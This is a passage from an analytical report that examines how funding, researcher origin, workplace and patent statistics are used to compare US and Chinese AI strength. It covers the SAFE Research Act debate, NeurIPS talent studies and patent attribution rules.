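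The study by Miao and colleagues would meet the committee's basic test. Its acknowledgement names a grant from the Air Force's research office and another from the NSF, and one of its five authors works at Beijing University of Technology. Counting by funder credits the study entirely to the United States, while counting by author address gives the United States three fifths and Canada and China a fifth each. The committee's argument treats a paper like this as a gain for China at American expense, even though this one is about publication statistics. The acknowledgement also lists which authors each grant supported, and the author in Beijing isn't among them. A search that matches funders with addresses misses this detail, so an American-funded paper with a Chinese co-author can easily be mistaken for evidence that American money supported a Chinese researcher.

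### The replies from universities and scientists

*CCP on the Quad* also criticised joint institutes that American universities run with Chinese partners. Georgia Tech decided to close its institute in Shenzhen, and Berkeley began to give up its ownership of another. Both universities disputed many of the findings, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Research Aided Chinese Military Technology, House Republicans Say*, though Berkeley conceded that it could not see some of the research at its institute.

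The larger dispute was over the SAFE Research Act, a bill that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, attached to *Fox in the Henhouse*. It would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with institutions that a foreign adversary controls and that pose a security risk. The House included the act in its version of the annual defence bill for 2026.

The Association of American Universities (AAU) asked Congress to remove the provision because it said the definitions of "hostile foreign entity" and "affiliation" were so broad that they would cover any agreement with any Chinese university, including any from the previous five years. In a letter also signed by a second university association, AAU defended the Pentagon's practice of judging risks project by project. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the associations argued that this practice allows joint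 work in fields where China is already ahead and Americans can learn from it.

More than 750 researchers at 210 American institutions signed a separate letter against the bill, organised by the professors Peter Michelson and Steven Kivelson. The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025), which supported the letter, warned that the bill would make it harder to attract foreign talent. Yang, Freeman and Deng (2025) also opposed the bill in *SAFE Act Hinders US–China Collaboration*, published in *Science*.

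The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) reports that the Senate's version of the defence bill didn't include the act and that Congress left it out of the final text. But the pressure on universities continued in August 2026, when the Pentagon ordered 30 institutions to audit their ties with Chinese entities of concern. Moolenaar welcomed the order in a House Select Committee on China statement (2026).

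The two sides disagree mainly about whether joint research helps China more than it helps the United States. Funding acknowledgements record who paid for the research, not who benefited, so they can't resolve this disagreement. They are better evidence that Pentagon-funded researchers often worked with Chinese institutions that the US government had put on restricted lists. The committee found that the rules still allowed this in many cases.

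### Papers funded and money spent

The committee's press release on the 2025 report, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), puts the funding for some 1,400 publications at more than $2.5 billion, or about $1.8 million each. That is about six times the median federal AI grant, and very few papers cost that much. The total probably includes the full value of every grant that the papers acknowledged. If a $10 million grant supports 50 papers and one of them has a Chinese co-author, this method counts all $10 million.

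A country can likewise spend more than another on research and development (R&D) and still get credit for fewer papers. According to Miao and colleagues, China's R&D spending in 2020 was 84% of the American figure. Yet Chinese funders' share of funded papers in 2018 was nearly twice that of American funders. This is largely because R&D spending includes product development, which companies rarely write up in journals.

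The difference is extreme in AI, where most of the money is private. Stanford HAI estimates that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. China leads in AI publications by 2.4 to 1.

The investment figures come from Quid, a data company, and cover venture capital and similar private financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. They leave out China's government guidance funds, which state bodies set up to earn a return while directing money to strategic industries. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and warns that private investment figures alone probably understate China's spending.

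The $184 billion covers 24 years and the $12.4 billion covers one, so the two can't simply be added. Even if the guidance funds had invested all $184 billion in the last ten of those years and kept up that pace in 2025, they would have added $18.4 billion that year, bringing China's total to about $31 billion. The American lead would have shrunk from 23 to 1 to about 9 to 1. To close the gap, the funds would have had to invest about $273 billion in 2025, far more than they did in all 24 years.

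So the omission matters a lot for the size of the American lead but almost certainly not for who is ahead. The US government also spends money that the private figures exclude, though much less. Stanford HAI counts about $5.9 billion in federal AI grants, contracts and similar agreements for 2024. It gives no comparable figure for China.

The investment figures also depend on an attribution rule. Stanford HAI writes in one place that the United States is "committing" 23 times more than China and in another that it has "attracted" the money. "Attracted" fits the data better, because Quid tracks money going into companies. The $40 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2025 would then count as American investment even if much of it came from abroad. The figure shows where AI companies can raise money, while a funder-based count of papers is meant to show who funded the research.

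Private investment figures also leave out what established companies spend from their own revenue. Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, none of which was venture financing. That is equal to more than half the American private investment total.

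## Crediting countries by where researchers come from

Analysts who want to know which country supplied the talent behind a paper count researchers by origin, usually the country of their first degree, because grants and addresses don't show this. By this measure, China has supplied the largest group of leading AI researchers since at least 2019. When researchers are counted by where they work, the United States was still ahead in 2022, but China had passed it by 2025.

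### First degree, birthplace and surname

MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) combined several signs of origin in its study of the 2018 NeurIPS conference. Its analysts found that 1,087 of the 3,824 authors had Chinese surnames, and they researched the careers of a random sample of 69. They took the country of an author's high school as the country of origin, or the country of the first degree if they couldn't find the school. They then scaled the sample result up to all 1,087 and estimated that 955 were "Chinese-born", although the method doesn't use anyone's place of birth.

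| Rule | Authors credited to China | Share of all authors |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese surname | 1,087 | 28% |
| High school or first degree in China | 955 | 25% |
| High school or first degree in China, and now at a Chinese institution | about 315 | 8% |

On these figures, a count by surname would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of the authors it credited to China. A researcher from Shanghai can share a surname with one whose family has lived in Singapore or California for generations. A surname count also misses people from China with Tibetan or Uyghur names. Crediting China with every Chinese-named author in the world measures ancestry, which doesn't enable a government to hire or tax those authors. Surnames appear on every paper, but they are more useful for narrowing a search, as MacroPolo used them, or for checking whether a database is missing more addresses for one group than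 for another.

The last row depends on a small sample. MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7.8 percentage points, which is about right for the estimate of 955. But its figures for where those people worked (59% at American institutions and 33% at Chinese ones) are based on about 61 people, so the margin for those figures is closer to 12 points.

A researcher's first degree is easier to find than their birthplace and gives some indication of which universities trained them, but it misclassifies people who moved abroad before university. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet image collection, grew up in Sichuan, finished high school in New Jersey and took a first degree at Princeton. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, presents Li as an example of Chinese talent and then reports that nearly 60% of the AI elite took their first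 degrees in China, a measure that would count Li as American.

A first degree is also poor evidence of citizenship. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) describes 42% of its researchers as "foreign nationals" because they work outside the country where they took their first degree. By this measure, an American who took a first degree in Toronto and then returned to the United States to work would be a foreign national, while a Chinese citizen who took a first degree in Boston and stayed there to work would not.

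Counting by doctorate gives another result. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) states that the United States "still produces a larger share of top AI researchers". That seems to conflict with MacroPolo's count of first degrees, in which China had 47%, but it could be true if "produces" refers to graduate training. Even then, a count of American doctorates would credit the United States with many foreigners, since non-citizens make up nearly half of the AI-related doctoral graduates of American universities, according to the White House report.

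### Who counts as "top-tier"

MacroPolo also based its later studies on NeurIPS, and called the authors "top-tier" or roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. The percentage comes from the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, so it is a share of submitted papers. Researchers who submitted nothing, perhaps because their employers keep their research secret, are left out of both the top 20% and the other 80%.

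The label also covers a fast-growing group. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* includes a narrower group, roughly the top 2%, for whom the United States was "far and away" the leading place to work in 2022. In AI World's figures for ICLR 2026, American institutions similarly did better on talks than on posters. A country's rank among everyone with a NeurIPS paper may therefore differ from its rank among the very best.

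Counts of where researchers work also depend on how "work" is defined. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), on the 2019 conference, includes graduate students, so a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford counts as working in the United States. One of its charts assigns researchers to the country where their institution has its headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts toward the United States. Another chart assigns them to the country where they are located.

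### From 29% to 57%

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and two organisations have since repeated its study for that year's conference. The Economist published its version first, and the Carnegie Endowment followed in September 2026 with *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of its China centre. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the workplace figures for the two earlier conferences.

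| Conference | Source | First degree in China | Working in China | Working in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sheehan and Zhuang | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo; workplaces from Sheehan and Zhuang | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | The Economist | 51% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 41% | 34% |

Of the 675 researchers counted in 2019, 29% had earned their first degree in China and 20% in the United States, but 11% worked in China and 59% in the United States. MacroPolo calculated what would happen if everyone with a Chinese first degree had to leave the United States and went to China. The United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers, and its lead over China would shrink by two thirds. The calculation uses first degrees as a proxy for nationality, so it also counts people who had long been American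 citizens as moving to China.

Readers often confuse where researchers work with where they earned their first degrees. In July 2026, two charts circulated on Chinese social media. One showed China ahead by where NeurIPS first authors work, and the other showed that 47% of researchers earned their first degrees there. Many people concluded that China had overtaken the United States in AI generally. In *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), published on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Xi Chunying objected that a chart of first degrees doesn't show that those people work in China, and that neither chart measures a country's overall strength in AI.

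The two rows for 2022 describe the same MacroPolo study, so they should agree, but their American workplace shares differ by four points. I see no published explanation for the difference.

 Measured from 46%, the American share fell by 12 points between 2022 and 2025. Measured from 42%, it fell by only 8.

A country's share of authors can also fall while its number of authors rises. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the United States had at least 60% more NeurIPS authors in 2025 than in 2022, even on the figures that show the steeper fall in its share. During China's earlier rise, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*, the number of authors with Chinese first degrees grew about tenfold, from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018, but their share of all authors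 rose only from 14% to about 25%.

### Two samples of one conference

For 2025, the Carnegie Endowment's figure for the share of researchers with a first degree from China is six percentage points higher than The Economist's, most likely because the two chose which researchers to count in different ways.

NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that Ma and Yang took career histories from OpenReview, where researchers enter their own details, and processed them using AI tools with human checks. They kept only the 10,280 or so authors whose histories ran from first degree to current employer, so the sample isn't random. If researchers educated in China fill in their profiles more fully than others do, the method will overstate China's share. MacroPolo's 2022 edition used a random sample, so some of the rise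 in China's share since then could come from the change in sampling.

The Economist drew 600 papers at random and traced almost 4,000 authors. Sampling papers avoids incomplete profiles, but it gives more weight to people who write a lot. Someone with five papers at the conference is about four times as likely to be in the sample as someone with one.

The two studies agree closely on most other points. In both, China leads by about 1.2 to 1 when authors are counted by where they work. Among authors with a first degree from China, 68% worked in China according to The Economist and 69% according to the Carnegie Endowment, up from roughly a third in 2019.

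Sources may disagree about how far the United States relies on Chinese talent. Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives MacroPolo's figures for 2022, when 38% of top-tier researchers in the United States had first degrees from China and 37% had them from the United States. Ma and Yang report that the Chinese share has since risen by four points, which would bring it to about 42%. The Economist puts it at roughly 35%. Someone could use these figures to argue either that American dependence on Chinese researchers is growing or that it is shrinking.

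The Economist also counted lead authors across the whole conference and found 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States, or about 37% and 31% of the total. Its list of countries has no entry for Hong Kong, so it probably counts Hong Kong as part of China. That choice could decide which country leads, because the gap of 342 is about 6% of all lead authors and Hong Kong's universities are strong enough in machine learning to account for most or all of it. Hong Kong had 7.7% in the viral ICLR chart, though it covered only the top 50 institutions.

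The magazine questions whether the conference is a representative sample. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in laboratories that publish little. The magazine's figures for one such laboratory, OpenAI, look quite different. Of the 483 people credited on GPT-5, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though the list includes marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers could be higher. At Meta's "superintelligence lab", a leaked list described half of the researchers as from China.

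### Thirty to one

Ma and Yang also calculated that for every American-educated researcher working in China in 2025, 30 Chinese-educated researchers worked in the United States. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times, gives the same ratio. Within two weeks, readers could learn that China had overtaken the United States in elite AI talent and that it was struggling to recruit AI researchers from abroad.

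Part of the ratio reflects group size, since the study has more than four times as many people with Chinese first degrees as with American ones. Allowing for that, a Chinese-educated researcher was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-educated one was to work in China.

The number of Americans in China is also tiny. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the workplace shares to one decimal place (40.6% for China and 34.2% for the United States), which makes it possible to estimate headcounts. About 1,800 people in the study had a Chinese first degree and worked outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean only about 60 Americans in China. The 2022 ratio was 46 to 1, but it came from a much smaller sample and probably rested on a handful of people, so the drop to 30 to 1 is weak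 evidence that the balance has shifted.

Ma and Yang write that the United States "saw a net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and that China had a net loss of 1,729. The gain is almost exactly the number of researchers working in the United States (about 3,500) minus the number who took a first degree there (about 1,370), and the Chinese loss works out the same way. Both figures therefore include moves from earlier years, such as one from Beijing to Boston in 1998, although they are easy to misread as movements during 2025 alone. China can have a net loss on this measure even if more researchers move back each year than leave.

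By the same arithmetic, only about 2% or 3% of the researchers working in China took their first degree in another country, compared with about two thirds of those working in the United States. When researchers are counted by where they work, China's lead comes almost entirely from people it educated.

### Who stayed and who went back

Sheehan and Zhuang followed individuals instead of comparing one conference with the next. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 people with a first degree from a Chinese university who worked or studied at an American institution. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three had gone elsewhere. Of those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

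With 100 people, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the result is good evidence that most of this group stayed. It doesn't cover people who arrived after 2019 or who decided not to come. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that the change is happening among these groups, with more of China's best students never leaving. They also classify people by institution, so someone who had moved to an American company's laboratory abroad could count as having stayed.

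A headcount gives all ten returnees the same weight as anyone else. Five of them became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology firms and two founded companies. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. For a government worried about competitors, losing those ten may matter more than one would expect from a 10% departure rate.

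The Economist reports a faster return. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share back in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The 28% is compatible with the 87% because The Economist's group includes recent graduates and people who studied outside the United States.

### The people behind DeepSeek

The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, studied researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled investors in January 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the 223 people named on the company's first five papers. An update (Hoover Institution, 2026) adds two more papers, bringing the total to 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had been only at Chinese institutions. The update concludes that China now trains frontier researchers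 who never pass through the United States, and it bases its policy advice on that conclusion.

These studies define origin by a researcher's whole career rather than their first degree. Zegart and Johnston took career histories from OpenAlex, which records the institutions listed on a person's publications. Someone who earned a degree abroad but published nothing there would look entirely home-grown.

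OpenAlex can also make the opposite mistake and merge people with the same name. The 2025 study's list of American affiliations includes a children's hospital, a cancer centre and several drug companies, which are unlikely employers for so many language-model engineers. It also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, which doesn't match the usual accounts of Liang's career. Dejian Yang, a core contributor to R1, appears with a British branch of the drug-research company Pharmaron and a university in Sydney. The Economist found that no core contributor to R1 had a degree from outside China. Visits and jobs abroad could explain some of the difference, but merged records probably explain some too.

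A comparison of the two editions supports the same conclusion. Both have a "Key Team" of 31 people who appear on every paper. These should be the same people, because anyone on all seven papers must have been on the first five. In the 2025 edition, 14 of the 28 with known careers had been only at Chinese institutions. In the 2026 edition, ten of 31 had. The difference is more likely due to OpenAlex adding or changing records than to several members taking posts abroad between editions.

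The home-grown share is also uncertain because the update has no affiliation for 85 of the 356 people. It would be 41% if all 85 had spent time abroad and 65% if none had. Not everyone on the list is a researcher, either. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 authors, about a quarter of whom worked in data annotation, business or compliance.

None of this casts much doubt on the finding that a Chinese company can build a leading model mostly with people trained in China. The finding about returnees is weaker. The update reports that 70.3% of contributors who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China, and treats this as a failure of American retention. But a study of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company will find many who ended up in China, because Chinese-educated researchers who stayed at Google or Stanford had little chance of being included. A study of how many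 researchers leave the United States should start with people who are already there. Sheehan and Zhuang did this and found that one in ten had gone to China.

### Talent counts that leave out China

Some international comparisons of talent exclude China. Stanford HAI's 2026 report says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but it relies on a dataset from the company Zeki that doesn't cover China. The data can support a claim that the United States leads the other countries covered, but can't show whether it leads China, the country most readers will have in mind.

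The European think tank interface's study *talent in talent out* has the same gap. It tracks more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals and finds that the United States and India have the most, but acknowledges that data limitations excluded China's domestic workforce. It also finds fewer Chinese-trained workers outside China than before. This drop isn't necessarily a sign of Chinese decline. People who stay in China don't appear in the data, so the number would also fall if China were keeping more of its graduates, as the NeurIPS studies suggest.

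Digital Science, which does cover China, ranks countries very differently. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reports Digital Science's estimate of 30,000 AI researchers in China, far more than in any rival. The ifeng article cites the company's newer figures of 51,000 active researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States.

A rise from 30,000 to 51,000 in little more than a year is too fast to come only from new researchers, and probably reflects a change in the data or in the definition of "active". The original estimate already seems to have used a strict definition. Digital Science counted 23,695 Chinese AI papers for 2024, or fewer than 1.3 researchers per paper, while NeurIPS 2025 had more than four different authors per paper. The estimate must have left out many people who had written only one or two papers.

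Students make up part of China's lead. The Economist, also using Digital Science's data, reports that 47% of China's AI researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Applying those shares to the newer totals leaves about 27,000 non-student researchers in China and 9,800 in the United States. The ratio falls from 3.6:1 to about 2.8:1.

Combining Digital Science's total for China with Zeki's figures for other countries wouldn't fix the AI Index comparison, because Digital Science counts people who publish research, while a broader talent dataset may include engineers who never do. A sound comparison would apply one definition to every country. The NeurIPS studies do that, but only for the small group of people with a paper at that conference.

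## Assigning patents to countries and judging their value

In Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, China leads the United States by 6.2 to 1 in AI patents granted and by 2.4 to 1 in AI publications. The patent ratio depends on what analysts count as one patent, and on whether they credit it to the country of the patent office, the owner or the inventor. It also gives every patent the same weight, so many analysts look for signs of value, such as protection abroad or citations from later patents.

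### Applications, grants and families

A patent office may take years to examine an application and may refuse it. Counting applications instead of granted patents therefore records inventions closer to when they were made, but it includes ideas that never become patents. The count can also miss some applications. Roberge (2026), in *Patent and Trademark Indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026*, notes that American applicants can ask the office not to publish their applications, and that only about 70% are published.

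China's lead in AI patents is larger in applications than in grants. In the year to May 2026, China had 264,843 AI patent publications and the United States had 71,630, a ratio of 3.7 to 1, according to figures from the data company GlobalData reported by Tech Monitor, a technology news site. But China had only 0.41 grants for every application, compared with 0.79 for the United States. Its lead in grants was therefore between 1.9 and 2.5 to 1, depending on whether "publications" means applications alone or includes grants.

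These grant ratios aren't success rates, because the patents granted in one year come from applications filed in earlier years. This is how South Korea's ratio could be 1.04. A country whose applications are growing quickly will have a low ratio even if its patent office approves most of them.

China also grants utility models, which cover smaller improvements, expire sooner and undergo a much lighter check than full "invention patents". In 2023 it granted about two million utility models, more than twice its number of invention patents. The United States has no utility models. Despite the similar name, its "utility patents" are equivalent to Chinese invention patents. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares US utility patents with Chinese invention patents and excludes utility models. Stanford HAI's description of its method refers only to "granted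 patents", without specifying whether these include utility models.

Analysts can define a patent family, a group of related filings, narrowly or broadly. Stanford HAI uses a narrow definition, in which the filings normally share exactly the same earlier applications. The US National Science Board uses a broad one, which includes filings linked only through a chain of shared applications. Under the broad definition, a company that keeps patenting variations on one invention may have only one family. The board's *Translation to Impact* (2026) reports that American inventors received 12,000 AI patents from the US patent office in 2024, but had only 7,600 newly granted AI families across all offices.

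### One invention under three rules

Suppose a Korean company develops an image-recognition system at its laboratory in Beijing. Two of the three inventors live in Beijing and the third lives in Seoul. China's patent office grants a patent in 2023, and the US patent office grants one for the same invention in 2024.

| Attribution rule | China | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, counting every grant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
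| Office, counting only the family's first grant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inventor, whole counting | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inventor, fractional counting | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The inventor rule comes closest to measuring where people did the work, although it relies on inventors' home addresses. The owner rule identifies who controls the invention, but it can give odd results because a company may sell its patents or register them in the name of a foreign subsidiary. If the Korean company's Chinese subsidiary owned this patent, the owner rule could credit China.

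Assigning each patent to the country whose office granted it mostly shows where companies want protection. When analysts count only the first grant, the result also depends on how fast each office works. If the American office grants a patent first, the United States gets all the credit, even if nobody in the United States worked on the invention or owns it.

### What the 74.2% measures

Stanford HAI takes its patents from PATSTAT, a worldwide database that the European Patent Office maintains. HAI identifies AI patents by searching titles and abstracts for keywords and by checking the technical codes that patent offices assign. It then groups the patents into families and credits each family to the office with the earliest recorded grant, which is the second rule in the table.

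The report's charts label these offices as countries. One chart comparing countries' patent portfolios includes the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which shows that the patents were grouped by office.

For 2024, the method gives China 97,990 AI patents and the United States 15,920. (Stanford HAI's text has 15,290, but only the chart's figure fits the published share of 12.1%.) The regional figures add up to about 870 more than the world total of 131,121. Stanford HAI mentions that a few duplicates remain after the grouping, so some families are probably counted under two offices.

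The 74.2% is therefore the share of newly patented AI inventions that received their first grant from the Chinese office. It includes inventions by Korean, Japanese and American companies if China granted the first patent, and excludes inventions by Chinese companies if another office did, so it doesn't follow that Chinese entities own 74% of AI patents.

News reports often treat patents granted by a country's office as patents owned by that country. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* says that China "holds" 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024. The Next Web (2026) reports that "Chinese entities filed 69.7% of all AI patents worldwide", close to the 70% that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has cited. This appears to be the previous AI Index's figure for patents granted in 2023, since the article's 23.2% figure for Chinese publications also comes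 from that edition. If so, the article presents the share of patents granted by China's office in one year as the share of all AI patents filed by Chinese entities.

The last of these changes matters most because China's share was below 20% a decade ago and the American share peaked at 42.8% in 2015, so a total for several years looks very different from the figure for 2024. Fang and colleagues count 659,504 AI patents granted by the American office from 2010 to 2023 and 651,629 granted by the Chinese office. The Chinese office has granted more than the American office each year since 2020, but its total for the whole period was still slightly lower.

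### Counts by inventor and by owner

A worldwide count by owner would be the best test of the claim that Chinese entities own 74% of AI patents. The closest substitute is the National Science Board's count by inventor, which divides each patent family among countries by where its inventors live. It covers about 110,000 AI patent families for 2024 and assigns 75% to China and about 7% to the United States.

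| Count | Unit | Attribution rule | China | United States | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | Narrow families | Office of first grant | 74.2% | 12.1% | 6.2 to 1 |
| National Science Board, 2024 | Broad families | Inventor | 75% | 7% | 10.9 to 1 |
| Fang and colleagues, 2023 | Separate grants | Office | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Fang and colleagues, 2010–23 | Separate grants | Office | 651,629 | 659,504 | about 1 to 1 |

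For China, the office and inventor rules give almost the same result. "Chinese entities own 74%" misdescribes Stanford HAI's data, but the true share may be close to that. Even if Chinese owners had no patent families first granted elsewhere, foreigners would have to own about a third of the families first granted in China before the Chinese-owned share fell below half of the world total.

The American share changes much more, and the office rule seems to inflate it rather than China's, because foreign companies patent heavily in the United States. American owners received only 47% of all patents that the American office granted in 2024, according to the National Science Board. Among the leading AI patent owners that Fang and colleagues list, Samsung, Canon, Sony and Fujitsu appear for the American office, while Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Chinese universities are prominent for the Chinese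 one.

If American owners also held 47% of Stanford HAI's 15,920 American patents, they would have about 7,500, very close to the National Science Board's 7,600. The match must be partly coincidence, because the two counts are based on different definitions of patent families and AI.

The agreement on China's share may also result partly from how the National Science Board fills in missing addresses. Roberge, who documents the board's method, explains that it first looks for the inventors' country in other patents from the same family, then uses the owner's country, and finally assumes that the inventors live in the country of the patent office. A patent filed only in China with no address on record is therefore assigned to China under both the inventor rule and the office rule. The assumption is reasonable, since a foreign company would seldom seek protection in China alone, but it means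 the inventor count isn't a fully independent check.

Fang and colleagues' count differs mainly because of its broad definition of AI. They trained a language model on patents that experts had labelled, and it classed about a fifth of all recent patents in both countries as AI. They counted more Chinese AI patents for 2023 than Stanford HAI counted worldwide for 2024. In their tests, 97% of the patents that the model flagged were about AI, and it found 91% of the AI patents. For the American patent office's AI dataset, they put these figures at 40.5% and 37.5%.

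Their total for American AI patents in 2023 looks too low. They count 227,499 American patents of all kinds for that year, but the National Science Board counts 326,000 for 2024 and reports that patents to American owners fell slightly between the two years. A real increase of more than 40% is therefore very unlikely, and their data probably omit some American patents. If about a fifth of roughly 326,000 patents concerned AI, as in their data, the American total would be nearer 69,000 and China's lead would be 2.7 to 1 instead of 3.8 to 1.

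### Patents filed abroad

Applying for a patent in another country means paying for fees, lawyers and often translation, so many analysts take a foreign application as a sign that the owner expects the invention to be valuable. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) counts only foreign-oriented patent families, in which the applicant has sought protection beyond its home office. Its case studies cover agricultural and clean technologies, so they don't show who leads in AI by this measure.

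Roberge's documentation shows that the National Science Board's figures include inventions patented in only one country. This is easy to miss because NCSES, the US statistics agency that prepares the figures, titled a 2026 chart *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy*, and the Board's report links such families to an international application system. China's 75% is therefore a share of families from all over the world, including a great many that may have been patented only in China.

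Figures for foreign filing across all technologies suggest that few Chinese patents would pass. Chen and Esposito (2026) report in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* that 1% of Chinese patents are also filed at the American or European office. A newsletter from a Japanese bank, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), reports that applicants file fewer than 10% of China's patent applications internationally. Both figures can be right, because an application in Japan or India would count as international but not as an American or European filing.

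Whether 1% or 10% of Chinese AI patent families include a foreign filing could change which country leads. The National Science Board's figures imply about 82,500 Chinese AI families for 2024, compared with 7,600 American ones. If half of the American families, or 3,800, included a foreign filing and 1% of the Chinese families did, China would have 825 and the United States would lead by more than 4 to 1. With the same American share but 10% of the Chinese families, China would have 8,250 and lead by more than 2 to 1. Choosing between these results requires a foreign-filing rate for Chinese AI patents, which may be higher than the rate for all Chinese patents.

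MUFG argues that patents filed only in China have passed only Chinese review and give their owners little power to enforce them overseas. The point about enforcement is correct, but the point about review is weaker as a criticism of quality. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research that found the Chinese and American offices' examination standards broadly comparable.

A patent that covers only China can also be very valuable, because it protects sales in one of the world's largest markets. State Grid, the state-owned electricity company, is among China's leading owners of AI patents, and most of its customers are Chinese. A system that predicts faults in its power lines could save it a lot of money even if it were patented only in China. A Belgian company with the same invention would probably need protection in several countries to reach even a fraction of that many customers, and its patent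 would then count as foreign-oriented.

The test therefore favours exporters and companies from small countries. Politics can also affect the results, since a Chinese company that American rules keep out of the US market has less reason to patent there. Some American inventions also fail the test because, as the National Science Board notes, the US government forbids foreign patents on inventions with national security implications.

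Counting patents at a single large office has the opposite problem. Roberge warns that counting American patents overstates innovation in the United States, Canada and Mexico, whose companies are most closely tied to the American market. In the 1990s, analysts responded by counting "triadic" patent families, which have applications in the United States, Europe and Japan. They later added China and South Korea as those economies grew. Each version counts the inventions companies want to protect in a chosen set of markets, so the choice of markets affects how countries rank.

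Counting foreign-oriented families works well for claims about competition in world markets but poorly for claims about how much useful AI technology a country has developed for itself, especially if the country is as large as China or the United States.

### Citations to patents

The ranking reverses when countries are compared by patent citations. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 51.9% of forward citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024 and China with 29.8%. Japan follows with 6.9%, South Korea with 4.8% and Europe with 4.2%.

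Stanford HAI contrasts the United States' 51.9% share of patent citations with its 12.1% share of patents. HAI's citation shares cover 15 years of patents, but its patent shares cover only 2024, when China's share was at its highest. The contrast makes American patents look extraordinarily influential. Dividing each country's citation share by its patent share would give the average American patent almost 11 times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

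Fang and colleagues' totals for 2010 to 2023 allow a fairer, though rough, comparison. The two countries have nearly equal numbers of patents in these totals, and the American advantage is only about 1.7 to 1. The true advantage is smaller if the data are missing American patents. The age of the patents probably also explains part of it, because more of the American ones date from the early years.

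Stanford HAI also estimates how long patents take to receive their first citation, adjusting for the shorter time recent patents have had to be cited. After ten years, about 19% of American AI patent families would still have no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. The age of the patents therefore doesn't fully explain the American advantage in citations.

Differences between patent offices may explain some of what remains. American applicants and examiners have to list all the relevant earlier work they know of, while European examiners list only the most relevant. Roberge gives totals of 267 million citations in American patents and 14 million in European ones, or about 19 to 1. Stanford HAI also reports a strong home bias in every country's patent citations, as there is in citations to papers. Long American reference lists and a preference for citing domestic patents would together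 raise the American citation count even if the inventions were no better.

The National Science Board tries to correct for this by giving a citation less weight if it comes from a long list:

weight of a citation = 1 ÷ number of patent families cited by the citing family

A citation from a family that cites three others counts as 0.33, and one from a family that cites six counts as 0.17. The Board then adjusts for age and technology and identifies the top 1% of families worldwide. In 2021, 1.7% of American inventors' AI families were in this group, down from 2.7% in 2010. Even after the correction, the American share was still above the world average of 1%.

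Even this result may favour the United States. Roberge expects the remaining differences in citation practice to help countries that patent heavily in the American market score well. The Board's summary also misdescribes the figure as the American share "of the top 1% list", which would mean that inventors outside the United States had more than 98% of the most-cited AI patents.

Studies even seem to disagree about which country relies more on the other's patents. Stanford HAI finds that American patents often cite Chinese ones and that Chinese patents cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors depend more on American technology than the reverse. They use a measure that allows for the number of patents available to cite:

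relative propensity = (foreign citations ÷ foreign patents) ÷ (home citations ÷ home patents)

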